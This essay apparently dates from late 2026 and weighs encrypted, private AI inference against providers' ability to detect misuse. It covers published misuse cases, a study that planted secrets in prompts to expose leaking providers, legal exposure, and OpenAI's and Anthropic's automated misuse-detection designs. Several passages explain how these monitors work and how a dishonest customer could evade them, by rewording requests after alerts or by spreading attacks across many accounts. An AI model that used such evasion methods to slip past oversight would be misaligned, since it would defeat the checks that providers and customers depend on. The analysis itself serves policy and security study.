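A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic had Claude write scripts, staff contracts and forged government documents for a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. The research project All Eyes on Wagner had found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created and funded the station in 2017. Most of the stories looked like the work of a local journalist. Anthropic identified the operation after a tip from the researchers, but doesn't say how long the user had been active by then.

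This was one of nine influence campaigns in Anthropic's September report. Anthropic found another, in Kenya, because OpenAI warned that someone it had dealt with before was active again on OpenAI's service. Anthropic says it found the other seven through its own detections or investigations, usually without naming the signal.

Providers can still receive tips when workloads are encrypted, but the tips are harder to confirm. In a related case, Anthropic matched a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa word for word with text that Claude had generated. With only metadata, it could have established that an account in the right city was active at the right time, but it would have had to decide how far to trust its informant. Microsoft was in a similar position with Unit 8200, though it could also search years of its own employees' emails.

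Tips between AI companies would probably become rarer if all of them offered private inference. OpenAI could still recognize a returning customer by a payment card or an address, but not by what the customer wrote.

### Rented machines in the background

In several of Anthropic's cases, the misuse also ran on a compute provider's machines. In mid-May 2026, a small team of Russia-based freelancers began building software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They rented a graphics processor for training models and trained an image classifier on footage of combat in Ukraine. Anthropic found the project because the team wrote its code with Claude Code. Anthropic doesn't mention whether the processor's owner noticed anything.

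Another case in the report involves a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms. The affiliate used ten rented Amazon machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Anthropic again found the operation through its own service and doesn't mention Amazon detecting it.

A model provider that can read customers' requests can therefore catch some of the misuse that a compute provider misses when it can't read their workloads, as long as the customer needs help from the model. If the drone team had used private inference as well as encrypted chips, neither provider could have seen what the team was building.

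A ban also affects only what the provider controls. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The platform runs on local machines with a local AI model, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

### Why the published cases are a skewed sample

Nobody knows how much misuse these companies failed to find. Anthropic describes the September cases as notable and novel rather than typical. It has also analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it found those accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so this larger sample also leaves out any misuse it didn't detect.

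Reports from outsiders could give a rough idea of the rest:

detection rate ≈ reported cases the provider had already found ÷ all reported cases

If outsiders reported 20 genuine cases of misuse and the provider already knew about 12, that would suggest it catches about 60% of cases. This estimate would be too high if outsiders mostly find the same conspicuous cases as the provider. Anthropic describes tips that started an investigation, but not tips about operations it already knew of, so this rate can't be calculated from its published cases.

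The sample could mislead in either direction. A company that reads prompts will tend to find misuse that shows in prompts, which makes reading them look more necessary than it may be. It might have caught some of the same people with better analysis of payments and traffic. On the other hand, the sample leaves out attackers who use open-weight models. The descriptions also use vague terms for detection, such as "internal investigations", understandably, because attackers read them.

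Both companies also benefit from presenting the cases in certain ways. Anthropic published its September report three months after it imposed the unpopular 30-day retention rule, and argues in it that it can't offer advanced biological abilities safely without retaining data. It also accuses competitors of copying, and uses the copying to argue for chip export controls that it already supported. Microsoft sells privacy to governments and businesses, so it benefits from emphasizing that it never opened a customer's files. It also attracts less blame if it didn't know what the files contained.

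The companies' embarrassing admissions are more credible than their reported successes. For example, Microsoft acknowledged that journalists had information it lacked. Anthropic reported that Claude helped with Chinese state surveillance across many sessions without any safeguard intervening.

### What each investigation would have had left

The table compares the cases under two kinds of encryption. "Metadata only" means nothing on the provider's side reads the content. The last column adds a classifier that reads each request inside the TEE and can send out a label, such as "hacking", with the account's name but none of the text. The entries are judgments based on the published accounts, and are least certain where the company didn't disclose the signal it used.

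| Case | What revealed it | What remains with metadata only | What automated checks inside a TEE add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls on Azure | Journalists, then Microsoft's business records | Everything Microsoft used | Perhaps labels on the unit's use of AI services, but nothing on stored recordings |
| Espionage through Claude Code | Sustained activity | Request rates and data volumes that also fit honest programmers, and no victims' names | Repeated hacking labels on the same accounts |
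| Data extortion | Not disclosed | Heavy use of a programming tool | Hacking or extortion labels, if the classifier knows this kind of attack |
| Mass copying of Claude | Connected accounts, payments, timing and repetitive prompts | Most of the evidence, unless a relay hides the users | Labels for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning |
| Virus research platform | A classifier's block | Signs of a disguised location | The block and a warning, but little of the later investigation |
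| Dating apps | Not fully disclosed; most accounts came through proxy networks | Connections between accounts | Very little, since single exchanges look harmless |
| Hacktivist on stolen keys | Not disclosed | Shared network addresses, if the attacker is careless | Hacking labels on keys that belong to unlikely customers |
| Radio Lengo Songo | A tip from researchers | The tip, and whatever the account's records show about its owner | Perhaps labels for propaganda or forgery, which would partly confirm the tip |

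## Why keep providers from seeing customer data?

A provider that can read prompts to catch misuse can also lose them to a thief, hand them over to a court, or use them in ways the customer never agreed to. The case for encryption is based on these risks. Some arguments are for keeping data from only the compute provider, some from the model provider, and some from a government that could give orders to either.

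### Chats in court and in contractors' hands

On May 13, 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted. The New York Times wanted them as possible evidence in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI said the order didn't affect its Enterprise customers or those with zero data retention (ZDR). The duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025, but the court also compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats, as *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* recounts.

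The order overrode a deletion promise made to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* warns that such litigation could expose intimate fragments of conversations, and that someone who doesn't feel safe asking an AI assistant about a worrying symptom may not ask. That second harm is real but very hard to measure, because nobody records the questions people decide not to ask.

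Courts need evidence, though, and they can limit the harm to privacy. OpenAI was to remove identifying details from the 20 million chats, and protective orders restrict who may read material in a lawsuit. Chat records can also help users who sue the provider, but the provider doesn't need a readable copy if those users keep their own. OpenAI proposed something similar in response to the order, saying its long-term plans included encrypting ChatGPT messages with keys on the user's side, so that even OpenAI couldn't read them.

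Users may also not expect provider staff to read their conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers. The contractors don't see usernames, and a filter first removes personal information, but OpenAI acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

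This reading is unrelated to catching misuse, so a provider could stop it and still monitor for abuse. But users can't tell from outside which kind of reading a provider does. Encryption removes that uncertainty by preventing both.

### Two million planted secrets

The best recent evidence on confidentiality comes from the security company Dragos. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Every prompt contained a unique web link and working credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Nobody else had reason to know these secrets, so if someone opened a link or tried a key, Dragos could tell which prompt had leaked.

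Attackers were stealing data from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. Those requests included a couple of hundred keys, and the attackers tested some of the keys within hours. Real customers' requests passed through the same machines, so the attackers almost certainly copied those requests too.

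The other leaks needed no break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a marketplace that sends each request to the reseller with the lowest price, where any reseller can keep customers' prompts by switching on logging. Some resellers, apparently individuals on home internet connections, tried the planted credentials on the researchers' test servers. One Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked zero data retention (ZDR) or "no data collection".

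The routing service OpenRouter dropped three providers and removed zero-data-retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that some of those removals were precautionary and that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

The study doesn't establish a rate of leakage across the industry, but it probably undercounts leaks because it can't detect a thief who copies prompts and never touches the bait. An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key, because an automatic scanner may have followed the link without anyone reading the prompt.

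*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) lists ignored zero-data-retention (ZDR) settings among its main findings. A promise to delete a prompt after answering it doesn't stop an intruder from copying it on arrival. Encryption would have prevented much of this exposure. An intruder on the host would have found ciphertext, and so would a reseller, if the customer had encrypted the prompt for a trusted execution environment (TEE) beyond the reseller and checked its attestation.

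But the protection works only when it is switched on. Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that one of the three dropped providers was apparently Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference, and that its breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

One of the leaks came from security monitoring. MiniMax, a Chinese lab, said on November 24 that its monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and automatically opened some of them, including links from requests marked ZDR. It said it had found no sign that prompts or answers reached outsiders, and it has disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed. Monitoring customers' text for threats can therefore break a privacy promise even when no one intends harm.

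A customer could respond to these risks by choosing providers more carefully. Dragos recommends dealing directly with the company that runs the model instead of a reseller, which it calls the smallest exposure available. That would remove many of the risks with far less effort than encryption. But the customer would still rely on one company's security, and Dragos also recorded large US providers opening links after a request.

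### What banks, hospitals and lawyers owe their clients

Some customers handle other people's confidential data. A US hospital can give patient records to a cloud company only under a contract that requires the company to protect them. Federal guidance from 2016 applies this requirement even to a company that holds only encrypted records and no key, so encryption doesn't exempt either side from the law. It does reduce the consequences of a theft, because a hospital generally doesn't have to notify patients if the thief got properly encrypted records and no key.

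In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association tells lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into an AI tool that learns from what users type. The technical standards under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act go further, requiring banks to have rules for encrypting data in use where necessary. Where that isn't possible, the bank must process the data in a separate, protected environment, much like a trusted execution environment (TEE), or take equivalent measures.

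According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, Taiwan's Executive Yuan also bars its staff from giving confidential information to generative AI, but allows some use of closed models on the government's own premises once the environment is confirmed secure.

These duties don't prove that encryption is necessary. Banks and law firms have used ordinary clouds for years, relying on contracts and audits, and most of the rules require reasonable care rather than a particular technology. The planted-secret study makes it somewhat harder for a firm that relies on a ZDR setting alone to claim reasonable care, because it has now been warned. Anthropic's retention rule also showed that a provider can change the terms such firms had relied on.

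Regulated customers are better able than most to detect misuse themselves. A bank already monitors its employees, and it can keep its own readable log of what they ask a model. If a trader used the model to plan a fraud, the bank could find the evidence even though the model provider couldn't. This doesn't help when the customer's own management is dishonest.

### Whose law reaches a European server?

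European customers worry about the US government as well as the provider. In 2013 Microsoft refused to hand over emails that it stored in Dublin, arguing that a US warrant didn't reach them. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires companies under US jurisdiction to produce data in their possession, custody or control wherever they store it. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval. He said he couldn't, but added that this had never happened.

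Cloud companies have responded with "sovereign" services. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with separate German companies and staff who live in the EU, but Amazon still owns it. French-controlled companies go further by running American technology themselves. Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. France's SecNumCloud certificate, which many public bodies look for, limits how much of an operator non-European companies may own.

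EU law already encourages keeping customer data out of providers' view. The General Data Protection Regulation doesn't recognize a foreign court's order to transfer personal data unless the order is based on an international agreement. The Data Act has applied since September 2025 and extends similar protection to other data. It requires cloud providers to take technical, legal and organizational measures against foreign government access that would conflict with European law. In April 2025, the European Commission announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, partly to give public bodies common rules for buying cloud services.

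Encryption seems to protect customer data from demands under the CLOUD Act. A company can produce only what it has, and according to the US Justice Department, the Act creates no new power to make companies decrypt. But the European Data Protection Board said in 2021 that it couldn't envisage an effective technical safeguard where a provider needs unencrypted data and foreign authorities can demand excessive access. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the provider no longer needs unencrypted data, though regulators may still doubt that this is enough.

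Even with full encryption, customers would have some reason to worry about US government orders. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, and customers rely on their signatures to know that a trusted execution environment (TEE) is genuine. An order forcing a chip maker to vouch for altered hardware or firmware would expose data that an order to the cloud company couldn't. No such order is publicly known, though a secret one might not become public. Encryption also leaves names, payments and traffic records readable, and an ordinary order can demand those.

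A foreign government can also cut off a customer's access to a service. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. Encryption can't prevent a loss of access, because the operator of an encrypted machine can still switch it off.

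The table is a rough judgment of how well three arrangements address these worries, assuming the TEE works and the European operator has no significant business in the United States.

| Worry | US company's data center in Europe | The same, fully encrypted | European-owned operator, no encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order for content | Company must generally comply | Yields ciphertext | Usually out of reach |
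| US order for account and billing records | Company must generally comply | Company must generally comply | Usually out of reach |
| US sanctions stop the service | Possible | Possible | Less likely, though updates and spare parts may stop |
| European order for content | Company must generally comply | Yields ciphertext | Operator must generally comply |
| Operator can inspect content after a report of misuse | Technically yes | No | Technically yes |

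European ownership and encryption therefore solve different problems, and only encryption prevents the provider from seeing misuse. A government that mainly fears the US government could choose a European operator, which would still be able to investigate misuse. A customer who distrusts every operator needs encryption, and one who fears both a foreign order to hand over data and a cutoff of service needs encryption and a European operator.

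### When safety monitoring becomes surveillance

A provider could make a monitoring system built to find bioweapons search for protesters by changing its list of topics. OpenAI has said that in its planned encrypted service, automated systems would detect safety problems, and only serious misuse might reach a small team of human reviewers. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* questions what would stop a provider from widening the criteria once it can see messages that match them. It suggests that services publish, in a form outsiders can verify, how often messages leave the encrypted system for review. This count would reveal a sudden expansion of monitoring, but not whether the messages reviewed came from terrorists or journalists.

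Governments do press companies to restore access to encrypted customer data. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering British users its strongest encryption for iCloud data, after the UK government reportedly ordered it to provide access. In 2021 Apple had proposed checking photos on users' phones for known images of child abuse. Critics objected that governments would demand searches for other images, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year.

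*Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) examines how far the US Constitution would let the government go in what it requires of compute providers. It starts with the Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024, which would require reporting on large models that could help with malicious hacking. Because a model's abilities can't be determined from chip counts, a strict version of the rule might force providers to look at customers' data and, where that data is encrypted, to build a way to access it.

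The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but it restrains only the government and those acting for it, so it doesn't stop a company from searching for its own reasons. Courts haven't demanded much proof of those reasons. In one case about child abuse material, Facebook's bare statement that it had a business purpose was enough. But a company that searches because a law compels it may become the government's agent. Lu thinks compute providers face this risk because there is no public sign that they now examine the models customers train, so they would struggle to claim that they were doing it for their own reasons.

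The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Encrypting data shows that the customer expects privacy, but courts haven't decided whether that expectation is reasonable for encrypted data in a cloud. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a reasonable expectation of privacy, because it resembles writing in a code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment never protected. Lu responds by citing later Supreme Court rulings on mobile phones and location records, in which the justices considered how much modern technology reveals.

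She concludes that the government can probably demand payment details and usage figures, because customers hand these over in the ordinary course of business, while encrypted content would stay protected. When workloads are encrypted, a compute provider can still see the payment details and usage figures but not the content. A reporting rule based on chip-hours and customer identities would therefore be the easiest to defend in court and the easiest to carry out.

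Lu also argues that forcing a company to write decryption software would probably violate the First Amendment, because code is a form of speech. This argument is less well established. Apple made a similar one in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI found another way to unlock it and no appeals court ruled on the argument.

Federal appeals courts also disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a program flagged but no employee viewed. In cases about child abuse images, the Ninth and Tenth Circuits have required a warrant, while the Fifth and Sixth have not. A provider that relied on a classifier and banned its staff from reading prompts could face the same question each time it reported a customer.

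None of this limits a company that chooses to monitor its customers, and the US Constitution does little to protect a dissident in another country. Those gaps strengthen the case for a technical barrier. The strongest argument against one is the Unit 8200 case, in which Microsoft respected the privacy of a military intelligence unit, and the people under surveillance weren't Microsoft's customers. Encryption protects whoever holds the account, and that may well be a state agency.

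Privacy groups complain instead that TEEs protect users too little. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) write in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), that end-to-end encryption helps provide mathematical guarantees that a messaging company can't read messages. They doubt that a TEE on the company's server solves the problem when an AI feature needs those messages, and are less concerned about features that run entirely on the phone.

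*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, which introduces an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially when the adversary is as powerful as the company running the service. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives some support for this view. The audit found flaws that compromised the privacy of Meta's system before Meta fixed them. EFF wants users to be able to turn off AI access, and wants AI built into a device to reach encrypted conversations only if they opt in.

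These doubts don't support monitoring, because the remedy for them is to run the AI on the user's own device, where the provider would have no prompts, traffic records or service to cut off. Someone who wants to preserve misuse detection should probably prefer private inference, which at least leaves an account and a place to run automated checks.

### Protecting the weights

Encryption can also prevent misuse by making models harder to steal. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without classifiers or an account, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The provider couldn't ban anyone from using that copy, so a single theft could make its monitoring of that model ineffective.

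An intruder with full control of an ordinary server can read a model's weights from memory. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic's 2025 report with the security company Pattern Labs, applies this approach to both customers' data and Anthropic's models. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains that once the weights are readable only inside the TEE, stealing them requires breaking the same protection that guards users' prompts. It calls this an important step toward SL5, the highest of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. SL5 is meant to withstand the most capable governments.

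This is a good argument for confidential computing, but a poor one for keeping the model provider from reading prompts. The same hardware can protect the weights and hide the prompts, but a provider can do the first without the second, because the code inside the TEE determines what leaves it. For example, Anthropic could keep its weights in protected memory on a rented machine and have that code send every prompt to its own investigators. The compute provider could not see inside the TEE, and Anthropic could monitor abuse much as before.

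The protection also has limits. Anyone who can approve new code for the TEE could approve code that exports the weights. And encrypting the weights doesn't stop distillation, because a rival needs only the model's answers.

### Would misusers simply go elsewhere?

The last argument is that monitoring may not catch enough misuse to justify the loss of privacy for everyone else. Free programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp run open-weight models on a personal computer, where no provider sees anything. If serious criminals use these programs, monitoring mainly exposes the prompts of honest customers.

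How far this holds depends on how good the open models are. In late 2026 the best of them trail the best closed models by months rather than years, so monitoring a closed model can delay criminals from getting a dangerous ability, but not for long. The delay is worth more against some dangers than others. Suppose a new closed model can find serious flaws in common software, and an open one matches it six months later. Software makers can fix many flaws in that time with the closed model's help, but a health system can't do much in six months to prepare for an engineered virus. The gap between open and closed models also determines how much a thief would gain by stealing a closed model's weights.

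Hardware is a smaller obstacle than it might appear. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes about 500 gigabytes. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for running models privately, NVIDIA's DGX Spark, costs $6,950 and has 128 gigabytes of memory. Holding the weights would take four of them, about $28,000 in total, and the model would run slowly. Smaller models need much less. Renting eight data-center chips costs about $16 an hour at the $2 per chip assumed earlier, and for light use, paying a hosting company by the token is cheaper still.

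An attacker who wants to run the largest open models, or hundreds of copies at once, has a strong reason to rent computing power. That gives the provider some leverage, mostly through identity checks, payments and the ability to cut the customer off, which all still work when the workload is encrypted. Compute providers don't routinely read customers' jobs even on ordinary machines, so attackers' need to rent is a much better argument for know-your-customer checks than for access to content.

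Private hosting of open models is already sizable. Miller reports that OpenRouter sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day in the month before November 11, and nothing afterwards. Phala's page showed only 648,000 tokens a day for that date, probably because the traffic was stopping then, so that figure greatly understates the service's earlier size. Even so, most OpenRouter customers who could have chosen encryption didn't, and TEE-based hosts together carried at most 0.5% of its roughly 25 trillion tokens a day.

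Most misusers may not switch either, judging by the state-backed groups and criminals that Anthropic kept catching on its own models. The effect of switching on detection is easy to write down:

share of misusers caught = share who stay × detection rate

If half of the misusers on a service leave for open models and the provider detects 80% of those who remain, it catches 40% of the original group. That is a substantial loss, but monitoring is still far from pointless. The 40% figure doesn't show which misusers leave, though. Careful and well-funded attackers are the most likely to run their own models, and they may also be the ones who would do the most harm.

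Honest customers can switch to open-weight models too. A hospital that can't get private inference from a model provider can download a model and run it on its own servers, and the provider then has neither the hospital's prompts nor its account records. Dragos thinks running models in-house makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work, so most customers won't do this. But the customers who switch have the strongest reasons to want encryption, and refusing it to them wouldn't let anyone check their prompts for misuse.

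## Can software check for misuse when no employee may read the data?

A bank that won't let a model provider's employees read its prompts may still let a program read them, as long as the program can't pass them on. Since August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced misuse detection of this kind. A program reads prompts and answers where no employee can, checks them for signs of misuse, and releases only a short signal, such as "hacking, high severity".

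This protects customers only if the signal is small. Suppose the program can choose among 16 kinds of misuse and four levels of severity. Each of the 64 possible labels then carries six bits of information, less than a computer normally uses to store a single letter. Even a faulty program could leak a customer's text only very slowly through these labels. A program that could write a free-text summary could repeat a client's name or a password.

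The program could run inside a TEE or on an ordinary server that staff aren't allowed to look into. Neither company's announcement mentions a TEE. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that hiding data from employees doesn't hide it from the company's systems, because the company's software has to decrypt the text to scan it. These designs therefore protect customers better against curious employees than against hackers, since an intruder who takes over the program can read whatever it reads.

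### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19, 2026. The same classifiers as before first judge each request in isolation. The prompt and answer then go into storage, either on infrastructure the customer controls or on OpenAI's, under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI counts only storage on the customer's infrastructure as zero data retention (ZDR).

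Automated systems scan the stored text and compare related requests to look for people who keep probing the safeguards, coordinate several accounts, or pass off an attack as routine research. They are also meant to catch AI agents that continue after the user has told them to stop.

If the systems detect possible misuse, the customer gets a full alert and OpenAI gets only the category and severity. OpenAI then decides whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff can't open the text even after a flag, so the customer investigates using its own records and can choose to share some of them with OpenAI.

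Somebody still has to keep the text, or at least a summary of it. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research argues that a system can't detect behavior over time unless it retains some information. He sees zero data retention (ZDR) as moving the burden of keeping evidence to the customer.

OpenAI's staff will still review suspected child sexual abuse images, as they already do under ZDR. Few customers would object to that, but it means some content can still reach employees. Only OpenAI's rules and software prevent other content from reaching them the same way, and outsiders can't yet inspect the software.

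The system covers eligible business and API customers, not ordinary ChatGPT accounts. Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but the paper doesn't appear to be public.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

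Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1, 2026. It developed the system with more than 100 customers, many of which had found the company's 30-day retention rule hard to accept. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic consulted every US bank that regulators consider systemically important worldwide.

EFS stores prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud account, for example on Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. The 30-day requirement remains, but the customer holds the records, sets the access rules and keeps the audit log. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the text reaches that storage.

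The customer can also encrypt the records with its own key. Anthropic's general guide *What are customer-managed encryption keys* explains that the customer creates the key in a cloud key-management service and lets Anthropic use it. Anthropic's software can therefore still read the records, but the service logs every use of the key for the customer, who can presumably also withdraw permission.

Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop hacking tools or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the report from storage or through an API and looks up the conversations in its own records. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that customers investigate these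 alerts internally.

Who runs the checks depends on where the customer buys Claude. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company's software scans the prompts for signs of misuse. The data stays in the cloud company's environment, and Anthropic, the model provider, doesn't receive the prompts. Neither company's staff can review the conversations.

EFS entered public beta in late November 2026 for customers of Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, with Microsoft to follow. By default, Amazon keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic on Bedrock for up to 30 days, and its staff may review whatever a classifier flags. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers eligible for EFS have zero retention until December 31, 2026. After that, the 30-day retention will apply to their traffic too, though Amazon plans to let them keep the data in their own storage under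 their own keys.

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Preview with early customers in August 2026; later progress unclear | Public beta since November 2026 |
| Where the text sits | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's | Customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses |
| Who controls the keys | Customer, for text stored at OpenAI | Customer, if it chooses |
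| Who runs the checks | OpenAI's automated systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic, Amazon or Google |
| What the customer receives | Full alert | Safety Case without prompts or answers |
| What the model provider receives | Category and severity | Not clearly stated |
| Whose staff can read flagged text | Customer's, except for suspected child abuse images | Customer's; Anthropic's announcement doesn't discuss child abuse images |
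| Who decides on a ban | OpenAI | Anthropic can enforce its rules, but on what evidence from EFS is unclear |

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storing and moving the data. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer that has turned on EFS may have only some of the protection.

### What the companies haven't explained

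Neither company seems to have published its criteria for an alert, the share of attacks its system catches, or its false-alarm rate. Without the false-alarm rate, customers can't estimate how much work they are taking on. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, which appeared before the EFS beta, found no independent audit of either design and no explanation of exactly how the software reads text that staff can't. It also raises the legal question of whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs from a customer's servers.

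Gogia thinks the approach is entirely feasible, since security teams have long worked from derived signals instead of raw content. He considers verification the hard part. A customer can inspect its own storage and key logs, but it also needs to know that the program sends out only the label. An audit or a properly attested TEE could provide evidence of that, but a promise that no employee has access can't.

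### Ten thousand alerts for 90 attacks

Suppose a model provider handles 10 million requests in a week, 100 of them malicious. Its classifier catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, which would be a very good result.

true alerts = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alerts = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

The classifier therefore raises about 10,090 alerts, fewer than 1% of them for real attacks, and misses ten attacks. At five minutes each, checking the alerts would take about 840 hours, or a full week's work for 21 people.

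The employees who review these labels need to see the text. Without it, an employee who receives 10,090 labels reading "hacking, high severity" can't tell the 90 correct ones from the 10,000 false alarms. If OpenAI closed an account for every label, almost all the closures would be mistakes.

Anthropic agrees that human reviewers help confirm misuse and clear false alarms, but says they should work for the customer. Many of its customers must follow rules about who may see legal or medical material, and their staff already have the necessary training and clearance.

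This answer is quite good for an honest customer. If 1,000 customers share the alerts evenly, each gets about ten a week, which is less than an hour's work. A bank's security team also knows whether the bank ordered a test of its own network that day, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI or Anthropic would have to ask. But a team that sees a hundred false alarms for every real one may stop checking alerts carefully.

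Software can do some of the sorting by counting alerts per account. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 10,000 accounts, each sending 1,000. An honest account would get one false alert on average. If false alerts fell at random, about 37 honest accounts would get five or more, and almost certainly none would get ten or more. An attacker who sent all 100 malicious requests from one account would get about 90 alerts. A rule that ignores accounts with fewer than ten alerts would reduce the week's 10,090 alerts to one suspicious account, without anybody reading a prompt.

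In practice, though, false alarms aren't spread randomly across accounts. A company that tests other firms' defenses might set off the hacking classifier fifty times a week. An attacker who spread the 100 requests over 100 accounts would add only about one alert to each, so none would stand out. Counting alerts works well against careless attackers, but the provider still needs context to clear the security company and to link the 100 accounts to one attacker.

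### When the alert goes to the culprit

Sending alerts to the customer works best when somebody has stolen the customer's API key. The thief can use the model but probably can't open the customer's security reports, so the warning reaches the victim, who has good reason to cancel the key. Alerts also work against a dishonest person among the customer's employees who isn't on the security team.

Sending misuse reports to the customer works badly when the customer is the abuser. A front company that used Claude to break into other firms' networks would receive the Safety Case describing its own attack. It could ignore the report, or use it to reword its requests until the reports stopped. The provider could make this harder by delaying alerts or leaving out details, but honest customers would then have less to investigate with.

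OpenAI's design has an advantage here because OpenAI also receives the category and severity. It could close the front company's account after repeated severe alerts, even if the company denied everything. Anthropic has said that EFS flags go directly to the customer, whose staff then handle them. It hasn't made clear whether it receives copies, or what it does if a customer never responds.

Anthropic keeps the results of its ordinary safety classifiers under zero data retention and uses them to enforce its rules, so it would still know if a front company set off the hacking classifier. But those classifiers judge each request separately, so they can miss an attack that the customer spreads over many harmless-looking requests. Anthropic may then have to rely on that same customer to report the misuse.

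A dishonest customer could also tamper with the evidence. The records are stored in the customer's own cloud account under its own access rules, so it may be able to delete them or withdraw the key. The monitoring program would presumably detect missing records, and a provider could make complete records a condition of service. Neither company has said whether it will impose that condition.

The companies' best reply is that they offer these arrangements only to vetted businesses. That lowers the risk considerably, since a well-known bank is unlikely to be a front for hackers. But the vetting has to be good, and resellers weaken it. The virus research platform that Anthropic found in May easily reached Claude through a zero-retention service.

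### Finding threats that have no classifier

A classifier can generally find only the kinds of misuse it has learned to recognize. Anthropic developed its data extortion classifier from a case its investigators could read. Under EFS, nobody at Anthropic can read the conversations, and the company has promised not to train models or classifiers on them.

Anthropic can still learn from consumer accounts, business customers without EFS, outside tips and its own tests. Attackers who use those accounts will supply examples that help protect accounts with EFS. This should work as long as most traffic remains readable, but it would work less and less well if private inference became the normal way to use a model.

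The 30-day store does help with threats that providers learn about late. If researchers describe a new attack on Monday, the provider can train a classifier on their examples and run it over the past month's records by Friday. The provider couldn't go back much further, so it couldn't run a recheck like Anthropic's, which covered nearly a year of contractors' traffic.

Aggregate analysis can reveal new kinds of use without employees reading individual conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's system for this. Claude first summarizes each conversation and is instructed to leave out personal details. A program converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar summaries. Claude then writes a description of each group. The system drops groups with too few users and checks the remaining descriptions for private information before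 an analyst sees them.

In a test on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. In real use, it grouped conversations that looked harmless individually and exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. It also helped to find errors in Anthropic's classifiers, such as false alarms on people who asked for help with their own résumés.

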